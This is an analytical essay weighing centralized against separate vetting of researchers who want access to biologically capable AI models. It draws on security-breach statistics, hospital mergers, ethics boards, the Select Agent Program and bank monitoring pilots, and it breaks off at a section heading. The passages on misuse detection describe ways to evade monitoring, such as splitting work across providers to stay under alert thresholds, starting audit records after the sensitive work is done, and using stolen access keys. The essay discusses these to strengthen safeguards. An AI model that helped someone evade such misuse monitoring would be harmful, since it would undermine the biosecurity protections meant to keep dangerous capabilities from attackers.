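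The argument is weaker for the largest providers. A company like OpenAI has to protect its model weights, customer data and research, and it can use the same guards, monitoring and hardware to protect a vetting registry. If this protection were worth 20 units to the registry, the breach probability would be 0.5 / 21, or 2.4%, which is lower than the pooled body's. Paying its share of the vetting budget wouldn't transfer this protection to the body. Pooling might therefore make the company's applicants less secure, while making small firms' applicants much more secure.

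### Universities with one office in charge

Universities offer a partial test of whether central control improves computer security, because some make technology decisions centrally while others leave more of them to departments. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2017), in *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed American higher-education institutions for four years. Those with centralized decision-making had fewer breaches, and the difference was greater where the computing environment was more complex. Maryland Smith (2020), the University of Maryland business school where two of the researchers work, reports that the sample included 504 institutions and that those that benefited most had a mix of platforms, applications and vendors.

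A single body might achieve stronger security because a central office can order every department to install an update by Friday, whereas a university with forty independent departments has to rely on each one to do it. The more kinds of system there are, the harder it also is for a department's only computer technician to understand the ones they maintain.

However, nobody assigned these universities to centralize at random. A well-run university might be more likely both to have a strong central office and to avoid breaches for other reasons, in which case the apparent benefit of centralization would come from good management. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because a central office probably notices more of the break-ins that happen, which would make centralized universities look worse than they are.

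The study's larger limitation is that it covers authority within one institution. A university's central office can tell the chemistry department how to run its server, but a vetting body would control only its own registry and keys. It couldn't make a provider fix a weak login page, and an attacker who got in that way wouldn't need a credential. The university result therefore supports letting a central body set its members' security rules at least as much as it supports letting that body hold their applicants' files.

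Liu and colleagues also looked at universities that outsourced their information security, which is closer to pooling because a security firm can use the same overnight monitoring staff for many clients. A simple comparison could mislead, since a university may hire an outside firm just after it has been hacked or because it knows its own defenses are poor. After a statistical correction for this self-selection, the universities that outsourced were less likely to suffer a breach.

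However, this result supports arguments both for and against centralized vetting. If specialist firms can spread the fixed costs of security across many clients, a small AI provider can hire one and keep vetting its own applicants, without a central vetting body. Many small businesses already do something similar. In the UK survey, 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier.

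Outsourcing security cannot reduce the number of targets worth attacking. Suppose a shared security firm made each provider's one unit of spending as effective as five. Each provider's breach probability would fall from 25% to 8.3%, but a researcher registered with three of them would still face a 23% chance of exposure. An attacker could still bribe or deceive employees at any of the ten providers. The security firm would also have access to all of its clients' systems, so it would become a target for anyone trying to breach them.

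### Large firms report more incidents, but not in proportion to their size

Large organizations report more breaches than small ones, which one might not expect if bigger security budgets worked well. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 65% of medium, 46% of small and 42% of micro businesses.

Most of this is weak evidence of how good anyone's defenses are. The survey counts failed attacks as well as successful ones, even a fraudulent email that an employee deletes. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. A company with thousands of inboxes will receive more phishing emails than a company with five.

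Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, gives a slightly better comparison. Attackers had targeted the devices of 7% of large businesses and about 1% of micro businesses. Pooling would replace many small targets with one large one, so the large business's risk should be compared with the combined risk of several small ones. If ten micro businesses each have an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one becomes a target is about 10%, against 7% for the single large business. But a published figure of 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the chance for the ten could be anywhere from 5% to 14%. The 7% is also uncertain, because only 155 large businesses took part and it represents about eleven of them. These numbers are too imprecise to establish whether ten small firms or one large one is safer.

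The American dataset is much larger. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on more than 150,000 security incidents that became public through breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and similar records. The Institute, a research firm, compared the number of incidents in each revenue tier with the number of firms in that tier, so a higher figure means more incidents per firm.

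| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to number of firms | Increase over the tier below |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.53 | – |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2.1 | 4.0 times |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7.2 | 3.4 times |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 32 | 4.4 times |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 77 | 2.4 times |
| More than $100 billion | 620 | 8.1 times |

Incidents rise more slowly than revenue, which weakens the case against pooling even though the largest firms have by far the most incidents each. Each revenue tier is roughly ten times the one below it, but no step up brings ten times as many incidents per firm. Ten firms with revenues of $5 million each would together expect about two and a half times as many incidents as one firm with revenue of $50 million.

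The trend also favors large organizations. Since 2008, the annual probability of an incident has more than doubled for smaller firms, while for those with revenues above $100 billion it has fallen by between a third and a half (the study gives both figures). Cyentia suggests that larger security budgets may have kept up with the growing number of systems to protect, but calls this speculation because the records don't contain the causes.

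Both sources probably undercount incidents at small firms. A company that doesn't monitor its network can go years without noticing an intrusion, and DSIT and Home Office warn that the lower figures for small businesses may reflect poorer identification and reporting. Their survey at least asks a sample of companies directly, whereas Cyentia relies on incidents that reach the public record, where those at large companies are more likely to appear. A break-in at a tiny protein-design firm is unlikely to make the news. When Cyentia checked its 2024 data against incidents gathered mainly from news coverage, the median loss in the news-based set was $28.5 million, thirty times the median in its own.

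If small firms' incidents are missing, the true difference between ten small firms and one large one is bigger than the table suggests, which helps the case for pooling. But some of the large firms' incidents will have affected only one subsidiary. A vetting body with a single registry wouldn't have separate subsidiaries to contain the damage, and the table can't show how many incidents at large firms reached anything as central as a signing key.

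Revenue is also an odd basis for classifying a vetting body. One with a budget of $50 million would be well funded for a start-up, but tiny next to the companies it served. It would fall in the second-lowest tier, alongside regional retailers and mid-sized law firms, yet hold records that a foreign intelligence service might want. Typical firms in that tier don't face such attackers, so their incident rate probably understates the vetting body's risk.

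Over the past decade, intruders have most often gotten in by using a valid account, for example with a stolen password, according to the Cyentia Institute. This method featured in 43% to 60% of the incidents where the method could be identified, and its share has recently risen sharply among corporations with revenues above $10 billion. Expensive key storage does not stop someone who logs in as the employee in charge of it, unless a second person has to approve each use. Attacks on large organizations through their outside partners have also doubled, and a vetting body would be an outside partner to every provider that accepted its credentials.

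### The danger of moving in together

Hospitals have been pooling their computer systems for years, usually because one has bought another. The American Hospital Association's *Mergers Help Health Systems Keep Patient Data Secure* (2019) argues that larger health systems can often put more money, experts and technology into security. Supporters of a central vetting body make nearly the same argument. The association represents hospitals, many of which want permission to merge, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

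Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, tested whether data breaches become more or less common around the time of a merger. She matched proprietary records of American hospital mergers with breach reports from 2010 to 2022, which hospitals must file with the federal health department. She looked at the year before and the year after each deal closed, and compared the merging hospitals with hospitals whose own mergers would close at least two years later. This is better than comparing them with all other hospitals, because a hospital that attracts a buyer may differ from one that never does.

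The probability of a breach was about 6% in the merging group, compared with about 3% in the comparison group. It rose for buyers, sellers and the hospitals that changed hands, and the results were similar over longer windows.

Nearly all of the reliable increase came from hacking, which rose from 0.52% to 2.6%. Breaches through insider misconduct, such as lost files and employees looking at records they shouldn't, rose by around 30%, but with so much variation that the change could be chance. This helps to answer the objection that buyers, who inspect a hospital's computers before they sign, might only be finding old problems that would have stayed hidden. If that were the main explanation, we would expect misconduct to rise clearly too.

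In the year before a merger closed, when the hospitals' systems were still separate, hacking breaches were about ten times as common as in the comparison group (1.41% against 0.14%). In the year after, they were about three times as common (1.19% against 0.38%). Clement attributes the earlier rise to publicity, because hackers learn from news of a merger that a hospital exists, that it matters, and that its buyer has cash and so could perhaps pay a ransom. She attributes the later rise to incompatibility, because joining two different systems opens gaps that neither had.

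The increase was milder for hospitals with stronger management and finances. When the target was a publicly traded hospital, misconduct breaches even fell during the window. Careful organization evidently helps, though it is hard to know how much of this comes from good procedures rather than other traits of the hospitals that have them.

The pattern doesn't seem limited to hospitals. *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches* (Liang, Srinivas and Xue, 2025) studied 5,072 American public companies from 2004 to 2021 and found that firms that made more acquisitions had more breaches. This is weaker evidence against pooling than it seems, because a company that buys another takes over its computers as well as its customers. The buyer could have more breaches than before even if the two companies together had no more than they would have had separately.

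AI providers should have an easier transition than merging hospitals, because they would keep their own models, monitoring and customers and hand over only applicants' files and perhaps the power to approve applicants. They would also look somewhat less like a source of ransom money. But the new body would be hard to keep out of public view, because researchers have to know it exists before they can apply. Attackers would learn where the credentials were going to be held around the time its staff were new and its procedures untested. They might well concentrate on the body from the start.

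The old registries would still exist during the move. Suppose that, halfway through, each of the ten providers in the earlier example has kept half a unit of money and given the other half to the body. An attack on a provider would then succeed 33% of the time, and an attack on the body, which has five units, would succeed 8.3% of the time. If three providers and the body all hold a researcher's documents, and somebody attacks all four, she faces a 73% chance of exposure, compared with 58% under separate vetting and the 4.5% she was promised.

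This overlap can easily last longer than planned. Clement cites research finding that, among hospitals that started installing their buyer's records system after a merger, only about a third had it in place within three years. A vetting body could shorten the overlap by asking researchers to apply again instead of importing their old files, and by starting with one or two providers while outside testers were still trying to break in. Each provider would have to delete its own copy of a researcher's documents once the new credential worked, and keep paying to protect the remaining documents until it had deleted them all.

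## Does a single vetter judge applicants more consistently?

Separate providers can judge the same person very differently, as the virologist found with her three applications. A single vetting body would probably end these differences, but it is much less certain that its decisions would be right more often. It could still approve the wrong people even if it guarded its registry perfectly.

### Reviewers can agree and all be wrong

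Consistency can mean that vetters use the same rule, such as requiring every applicant to have a scientific affiliation. It can mean that they apply the rule the same way, so two reviewers would reach the same decision on the same application. It can also mean that they are equally accurate for everyone, so a freelance researcher is as likely as a professor to get the right decision.

Suppose a toxicologist studies a mold toxin in stored maize. Her institute closed two years ago, so she rents a bench in a shared laboratory and sells tests to grain merchants. She applies to ten AI providers for help developing a cheaper test. At first, each provider has its own rule, and four accept her business registration. The providers then agree to require a scientific affiliation, but their reviewers split five to five on whether a rented bench counts. After the providers add a note that only an employer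 counts, all ten reviewers wrongly refuse her. Under the same rule, all ten would admit a university chemist who planned to poison someone.

A central body can easily issue one rule. Getting one answer from each file is harder, because a body with thousands of applicants needs many reviewers, and two people at neighboring desks can disagree as much as two people at different companies. The body could give a sample of files to two reviewers and count how often they agree, but the raw figure would flatter them. If each approves 90% of files, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

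κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If reviewers agree on 85% of files and would agree on 82% by chance, they score (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Accuracy is even harder to measure because the vetting body rarely finds out whether its decisions were right. An applicant it refuses never gets the chance to misuse a model, and an approved applicant who is still planning an attack looks like the others.

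### Checks that lapse when people leave

In the lightest check in Carter and Butchello's framework, a developer confirms a user's email address and affiliation. Many of their interviewees thought this would reduce risk without burdening users much. But Carter and Butchello warn that some developers could struggle to keep up even this check, especially at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. They give no figures for how often checks lapse. For example, a doctoral student might approve users for two years and then graduate without leaving notes for the student who takes over the inbox.

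One case study describes a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological AI tools. People request access by email, and the foundation has felt no need for formal checks because it has mostly dealt with people it already knew. Its decisions may well be accurate, since it is hard to impersonate a longtime colleague, but it has no settled way to judge a stranger with an equally good project. Staff at US national laboratories, by contrast, were confident that they had the people and procedures to verify users.

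Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms that would host tools from several developers and manage access to them. Developers would no longer have to invent their own procedures, and the platform could apply the same criteria to every tool at a given risk level. It could also draw on an existing community. A research funder that ran a platform, for example, would know who held its grants and what their projects were. Carter and Butchello think this suits higher-risk tools particularly well, because decisions about who can use them depend on details of a person's project. However, it would make judgments more reliable mainly for people inside the community, so the toxicologist with the rented bench would gain little from it.

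### One ethics board instead of dozens

Replacing many reviewers with one has already been tried in American medicine. A committee called an institutional review board has to approve most research on people. Traditionally each hospital used its own board, so a large study went through the same review many times. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, a sponsor running a study at 50 sites could have to deal with more than two dozen boards, even if it had chosen a central one, because many institutions preferred to keep their own review.

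The sponsor then had to keep track of several versions of the consent form and of demands that often conflicted. The boards all reviewed the same study, so differences in study quality can't explain the conflicts. Some of the boards' differences may still have been reasonable. For example, a hospital where many patients speak little English has good reason to want a different consent form.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued a draft policy on single ethics review in 2014. Critics had complained that ethics review delayed the start of clinical trials, according to the *NIH Single IRB Policy Evaluation Framework Report*. OHRP (2020), a workshop summary from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, describes the requirements that followed. NIH grantees running multi-site studies must use a single board, as must multi-site studies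 under the revised Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects. Each hospital signs a reliance agreement accepting the outside board's review. An AI provider that joined a vetting body would need a similar agreement.

The case for centralizing review was partly about money. Applied Clinical Trials cites an estimate that centralizing could save 10% to 35% of costs. It also describes one Veterans Administration study that spent about a quarter of its first-year budget on staff to manage reviews at 19 sites.

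There is little direct evidence on speed. In an early test, thirteen sites in a trial of two influenza vaccine formulations handed their review to an outside board and got approval substantially faster on average than the one site that didn't. But that site could have been slow for other reasons. The sites had also volunteered, and the evaluators had no established baseline for costs, so they compared actual spending with estimates.

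Commenters on the draft policy published by HHS, the US health department, argued that ethics review added little to the delay between planning a study and recruiting patients. They also warned that single review could redistribute costs. Most institutions hadn't designed their systems to manage multi-site research, so serving as the central board would take substantial resources. Under a shared board, each hospital must also still complete its own non-ethics reviews.

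In later interviews, 34 people involved in drug and device research listed consistency and speed among the benefits of single review, but they also listed slower review, poor communication and uncertainty at local institutions among its problems. These findings don't show whether single boards protect patients better. The vaccine test measured time, costs and users' opinions, and a board that quickly approved a dangerous study would have done well on all three.

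The comparison with ethics boards supports pooling only on the narrow point that a single reviewer ends conflicting demands on a project. It gives less support to a single national body, because the rules require one board per study but allow different studies to use different boards. The AI equivalent would let any of several approved vetters check a researcher, and every provider would accept the result. Researchers would not have to apply repeatedly, but an impostor could look for the most lenient vetter. Ethics boards also seldom face applicants who are trying to obtain a weapon, so their experience is weak evidence of how well a central reviewer would catch a liar.

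### Who may handle anthrax

The Federal Select Agent Program is closer to AI vetting because it checks people. It controls access in the United States to listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly, and the FBI assesses the people seeking access.

A researcher can apply only through the laboratory that will host her, which has to register with the program. The laboratory's Responsible Official, the employee who answers for compliance, obtains a personal identification number for her. She then fills in a form, which goes to the FBI with her fingerprints. An analyst searches criminal, immigration, national security and other records, including classified FBI databases, and sends the result to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

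Federal law supplies the criteria, which the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) sets out. A "restricted person" includes anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive, an unlawful user of controlled drugs, or in the country illegally
- has been committed to a mental institution, or that a court or similar authority has found mentally incompetent in the law's sense
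- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization
- is a citizen of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country

The agencies may also refuse someone whom law enforcement or an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organization, or working for a foreign power.

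Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI gets an alert if an approved person is arrested. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a researcher approved at one institution can get access at another without a new assessment. This approval is very close to the credential a pooled vetting body would issue. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals, so at most 323 people, or 3.6%, were using one assessment at several institutions. AI researchers would probably reuse a credential more often, since using several models is easier than working in several laboratories.

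Refusals are rare. In 2024, the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted people. Seven were in the country illegally, six had convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment, and one met the mental health criterion. Refusals had ranged from 10 to 30 a year since 2015. From the program's start to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%.

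We can't tell from these numbers how accurate the checks are. The rules may deter dangerous people from applying, or laboratories may decline to put them forward. The checks may also miss people who have dangerous plans but no record. None of the 18 restrictions in 2024 was for a link to terrorism.

The criteria probably produce consistent decisions, because most are matters of record. Two analysts should agree on whether a court convicted someone of a serious crime. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a vaccine project is a cover story, but the federal program largely leaves such questions to the host.

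| Question | Who answers it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does a legal bar apply? | FBI | Fingerprints and government records |
| May this person have access to listed agents? | CDC or Department of Agriculture | The FBI's findings |
| Does this person's work require access? | Host institution | Job and current project |
| Is this person suitable for the most dangerous agents? | Host institution | Work history, references and sometimes an interview |

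The last question arises for Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. About half of the 230 registered institutions held them in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends judging the "whole person". A host can look at minor offenses that the FBI's assessment ignores, but it should consider how long ago they happened, the person's circumstances at the time and how they have worked since. It can ask former colleagues whether the person is honest or seems vulnerable to coercion.

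The Responsible Official makes the final decision, and can limit someone's access to working hours if their job doesn't require it at night. The host must keep assessing people after approval, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires it to give them a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The program also warns that even a national security clearance investigation may not cover everything a host needs to know.

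Two laboratories could therefore reach different decisions about the same person. The federal program accepts this inconsistency in exchange for the judgment of people who work near the applicant. An AI vetting body could similarly check identity and affiliation centrally and ask the institution about the person and the project. It would have less information than the FBI, though, because a private body would need a government to search classified databases on its behalf.

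### A bad rule with no way around it

A foolish criterion does more damage when every provider has to follow it. In 2024, the FBI told applicants that it could restrict them for using marijuana within the past year, even in states where recreational use was legal. It is hard to see how this rule identifies bioterrorists, though it arguably screens out people who ignore federal law. No laboratory can waive it, even for a researcher it has trusted for twenty years.

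Central vetting can also lose local knowledge. A department head may know that one applicant stopped publishing because he was caring for a sick parent, or that another with an excellent record has started asking for materials unrelated to his project. A reviewer in another city sees a gap in the first file and nothing unusual in the second. The central body can telephone the department, but it has to ask the right question, and the department head may not volunteer what she knows to a stranger.

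An honest researcher whom the vetting body refuses by mistake is harmed most. The refusal could shut them out of every participating AI provider, just as a restricted person in the federal program loses access to every listed agent at every registered institution.

Suppose three providers each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same honest researcher is 0.1³, or about one in 1,000. If one body with the same error rate vets for all three, it shuts out 100 in 1,000. Separate vetting also lets more attackers through for the same reason, since an applicant refused by one provider can still be approved by another.

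In this example, researchers get access to an average of 2.7 of the three providers with or without pooling. Pooling reduces the share of researchers who receive any refusal from 27% to 10%, but those who are refused lose all three providers, which could end their projects. Losing one provider is often only a nuisance, because a researcher can use another model.

Separate vetting also loses this advantage if all the providers make the same mistake. All ten reviewers refused the toxicologist because she had no employer, so pooling would not have left her worse off.

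### Researchers without an institution

Carter and Butchello warn that signs of legitimacy favor well-resourced institutions, and this bias matters more when one body makes every decision. In the federal program, an extreme case, independent scientists without a registered host can't get an assessment, however clean their records, and applicants must be physically in the United States. These requirements are reasonable for anthrax, which has to be kept in a suitable laboratory. Using an AI model takes only an internet connection, so a similar host requirement would exclude people for lacking a laboratory they might not need.

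Some researchers may also distrust whoever runs the body. Carter and Butchello note that international users might find it hard to join a platform run by a US national laboratory or another US government entity. One interviewee said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. With separate vetting, these scientists could at least choose which vetters to identify themselves to.

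Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than automated checks to evaluate the evidence. A human reviewer could accept the freelance toxicologist's customer contracts as proof that she does real work. The framework allows this, since it accepts a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence doesn't provide enough assurance. But reviewers will differ over what is reasonable, so judging unusual applicants more accurately may mean that reviewers agree less often. A vetting body could limit this by having two people read every unusual file and recording their reasons, so that similar applicants get the same decision.

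Carter and Butchello also call for transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria. Published criteria let honest applicants prepare the right documents and let critics point out a bad rule, but impostors can also use them to learn what to forge. This is less of a problem for the FBI's criteria, because an applicant can't erase a conviction by learning that it disqualifies him, than for a criterion such as a conference appearance, which an impostor may be able to arrange by paying a registration fee. A body could publish what it requires without revealing how it checks for forgeries.

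Appeal is the most direct remedy for a mistaken refusal. The Federal Select Agent Program gives a refused person 180 days to appeal in writing and state the factual basis, but the person remains restricted during the appeal. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. The original decisions may all have been correct, since a conviction is usually easy to confirm. But an appeal about facts can't fix a bad criterion. If the rule requires an employer, the toxicologist's appeal will fail because she doesn't have one. She needs a panel that can make an exception, or someone who can change the rule.

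Appeals also give impostors another attempt. Suppose a body wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants and wrongly admits 5% of malicious ones, and everyone it refuses appeals to a panel with the same error rates. If the panel's errors are independent of the first reviewer's, wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 1%, but wrongful admissions rise from 5% to 9.75%. The panel can improve on this only by learning something new, such as by calling the toxicologist's customers or visiting her bench.

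## Can a central body detect misuse that separate providers miss?

Any vetting body will approve some people it shouldn't, but it can still limit the harm if somebody notices them misusing their access. Supporters of pooling expect one body to notice more misuse than ten companies would. Much of this benefit depends on what the providers share with the body, because one that only vets applicants never sees what anyone asks a model.

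### What the application files show

Suppose an impostor applies as a university researcher, and the reviewer refuses him because the head of the department has never heard of him. A month later, he applies under another name from a small company, using the same grant letter with the name changed. A central body would have seen the letter before, but under separate vetting he would send this second application to a different provider, whose staff would have no reason to doubt the letter.

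The central body would recognize the letter only if it had kept something to compare it with. Strict deletion rules make a registry less worth stealing, but they also erase the evidence of an earlier attempt. Keeping only a hash, a short code computed from the file, would fail because the impostor's edit, however small, would produce a different hash. Keeping the grant's reference number would work better, because the impostor needs a real number in case the reviewer looks it up.

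Other signs of trouble appear only in the providers' records of how people use the models, and some appear only when several organizations' records are combined.

| Sign of trouble | Who can see it without sharing | What someone would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| One document used under two names | Vetting body | Nothing |
| Full-time jobs claimed at two institutions | Vetting body | Nothing |
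| A new application after a refusal | Vetting body | Nothing |
| Requests that don't fit the approved project | Nobody, if the provider doesn't know the project | The approved purpose, sent to the provider |
| Sudden change in how someone uses an account | Provider | An alert, sent to the body |
| One project split among three providers | Nobody | Scores or logs that identify the same person |

Misuse is hardest to catch when someone splits a project among providers. Suppose each provider gives users points for requests that look out of place, and alerts the vetting body when someone reaches 10. A person who collects 4 points at each of three providers triggers no alerts, so the body learns nothing, even though the total of 12 is above the threshold. To catch this person, providers would have to report lower scores too, which means reporting many more honest people. A virologist who uses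 models from all three providers for ordinary work might also reach 12.

Someone also has to know that the three accounts belong to one person. Companies that vet separately might have her under three email addresses and two spellings of her surname. A shared credential links the accounts, which may be the most useful thing pooled vetting adds to detection.

### Institutions vouch and hosts watch

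Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account, then watch for unusual transactions. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system for biological AI tools, with three tiers. In Tier I, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for her project. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions it trusts. In Tier II, the host screens the tool's outputs by comparing generated sequences with known pathogens and hazardous functions. In Tier III, the host tracks each user's behavior over time and starts a review when enough small warning signs have accumulated.

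The monitoring depends on knowing what the researcher said she would do. Someone developing influenza vaccines will generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer who knows this can let her continue. If a user who said he was studying mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the reviewer has a reason to ask why.

Pooled vetting could therefore make detection worse if it were badly designed. Organizations describe their planned work on OpenAI's application form. If a central body took over the applications and sent providers only each applicant's level of access, the providers' reviewers would see the viral sequences without knowing whether they fitted the project. The credential should include at least a short statement of purpose.

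Feldman and colleagues argue that their framework works because it distributes responsibility. Institutions know the researcher but can't see how she uses the model, while hosts can see her use but know little about her. A central vetter would therefore still need both institutions and hosts. The proposal allows for such a vetter for the riskiest models, with a federal agency vetting individual researchers while hosts keep monitoring them.

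The framework is still a proposal, and there are no results showing how many misusers it would catch. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a real employee who works slowly and carefully may escape notice, and that a state could set up a front institution to vouch for its people.

### How a suspension reaches every provider

Suppose a provider catches an approved user working on something he never declared. The provider closes his account and sends the vetting body his credential number, the time and a short reason. A reviewer there decides whether to suspend the credential everywhere during an investigation. If the reviewer decides to suspend it, the body marks it as suspended on a status list that all the providers' systems check.

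How quickly this works depends on each provider. One that checks the list at every login will block his next attempt, but it must also end any session he already has open. One that downloads the list once a day could leave him with access for up to 24 more hours. The body could instead issue credentials that expire daily, then stop renewing his. That would protect even providers that never check a list, but if the body's systems failed for a day, every honest researcher would lose access too.

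Suspending a credential doesn't stop its holder from applying again through another employer. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share an exclusion list of individuals and institutions that have lost access through misuse. They point out that a company may hesitate to ban a customer who can move to a competitor. With a shared list, the ban would also apply at the competitor.

Providers could share such a list and still vet separately, so this benefit doesn't require a central vetting body. A central body would mostly make the list more reliable, because it could match returning applicants by passport instead of name. It could also hear appeals. Feldman and colleagues require a human review before anyone loses access, but leave the appeals process to whoever runs the system. This is a large gap, because one company's mistake can block a researcher at every provider that uses the list.

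### A record that follows the design

A person can also split a project among tools that do different jobs, such as one that designs a protein and another that improves it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, proposes a record that would work across such tools. The paper focuses mainly on DNA synthesis companies, which can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe purpose.

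The proposal combines a structured history of the design, cryptographic signatures tied to particular hardware, and hash chaining, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, so anyone checking the record can detect the change.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They worry more that no governance structure exists to run the shared infrastructure, that an audit requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and that institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. A central vetting body could run the infrastructure, but it would still need people to review the records.

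A tamper-evident record also can't show what a person left out. Someone could do the suspicious part of the work with an open model and start the record afterwards. Berke and colleagues suggest that DNA suppliers begin with voluntary submissions. That makes sense as a trial, but a missing record wouldn't be suspicious while submission was voluntary.

### What Anthropic found and whom it told

Companies already share some information about misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The company that finds the misuse therefore decides who hears about it. A vetting body could require its members to report serious cases, so that warnings would not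 depend on one company's judgment.

But it would have had little to do with most of these cases. Except in one instance of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), the people responsible used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic's verification program for life scientists is for Mythos-class models, so a body that vetted only applicants for such models might have had no file on any of these people.

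The hacking cases show that a clean vetting record can be misleading. In one, attackers stole an AI access key from a company's software vendor and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organizations. Because the account belonged to a real customer, an identity check would have found nothing wrong, and only a change in the account's activity could have revealed the theft.

Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to outsiders who report security flaws, so the attacker could pass for a legitimate security researcher and, if the claim is true, was paid as one. A biologist with a real vaccine project could likewise give an incomplete account of her purpose.

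### A test with invented money launderers

The clearest measurements of what pooling adds to detection come from banking, although they use simulated data. For its report *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, generated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. It hid money-laundering schemes among these payments. In some schemes, money passed through layers of accounts at different institutions. Others used smurfing, which means breaking a large sum into amounts too small to trigger a report.

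BIS then compared how well detectors found launderers using payments from one institution, one country or all six countries. Fixed rules like those many banks use found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. Machine learning found more than twice as many from the same data. The best detector, which learned from who paid whom, found about 80% when it used payments from all six countries.

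False alarms also fell. For every 100 false alarms that the fixed rules produced at separate institutions, most of the machine learning models trained on labeled examples produced about 60. With a national view, they produced about 25, and some produced even fewer with the cross-border view.

BIS's *Project Aurora* (2025) reports detecting up to three times as much money laundering, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. These figures compare machine learning on pooled data with fixed rules applied separately, so they include the gains from both the better detector and pooling. Machine learning alone raised detection from about 25% to over 50%, so pooling added at most about 30 percentage points. Machine learning also removed about 40 of every 100 false alarms, and pooling data nationally removed another 35. An AI provider could get a good part of the improvement by buying better detection software,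 without sharing any data.

The test's design also favored pooling. BIS chose laundering schemes that crossed institutions, gave every institution complete records in the same format, and assumed that launderers' habits stayed the same over time. The most successful detectors had learned from payments labeled as legal or illegal. A vetting body would have few confirmed cases of biological misuse, so it would have to rely more on anomaly detection. The one method in the test that worked without labels did less well overall.

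Payments are also easier to connect than prompts. When someone sends money from one bank to another, both banks record the transfer, so pooling their records reveals a chain. A prompt sent to one AI model doesn't appear in another model's logs. Unless the text of two prompts shows that they are connected, a vetting body can link them only by knowing who sent them, so detection depends heavily on its identity checks.

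### Five Dutch banks

Five Dutch banks tried something similar with real payments. In July 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could spot. Together they handled 9.8 billion transactions a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* describes plans for the banks to share the names of suspect companies and build one screening model instead of five.

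The legal problems were greater than the technical ones. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* says that the banks shared transactions above €100, a threshold low enough to include a family's weekly shopping. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government, and the data protection authority both criticized a bill on such sharing. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the final version narrowed both the monitoring and the data that banks could share.

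By February 2024, a newspaper had reported that TMNL's model conflicted with planned European rules on money laundering. The EU adopted the rules on May 30 (FIU-the Netherlands, *FIU annual review 2024*, 2025). In July, the banks decided to wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, 2024). They said they would explore a model that complied with the new law.

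The Dutch FIU thought the decision to wind down TMNL seemed "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). Projective Group counted TMNL as a failure, but judged that the new European rules appeared to leave more room for sharing data (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025).

TMNL closed over a legal conflict, so its closure is weak evidence about whether shared monitoring catches criminals. It does show that an uncertain legal basis can end a project even after five willing members have worked on it for four years. A vetting body that wanted usage data about European researchers would be wise to settle its legal basis before any provider came to depend on it.

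### Buyers who stayed under the limit

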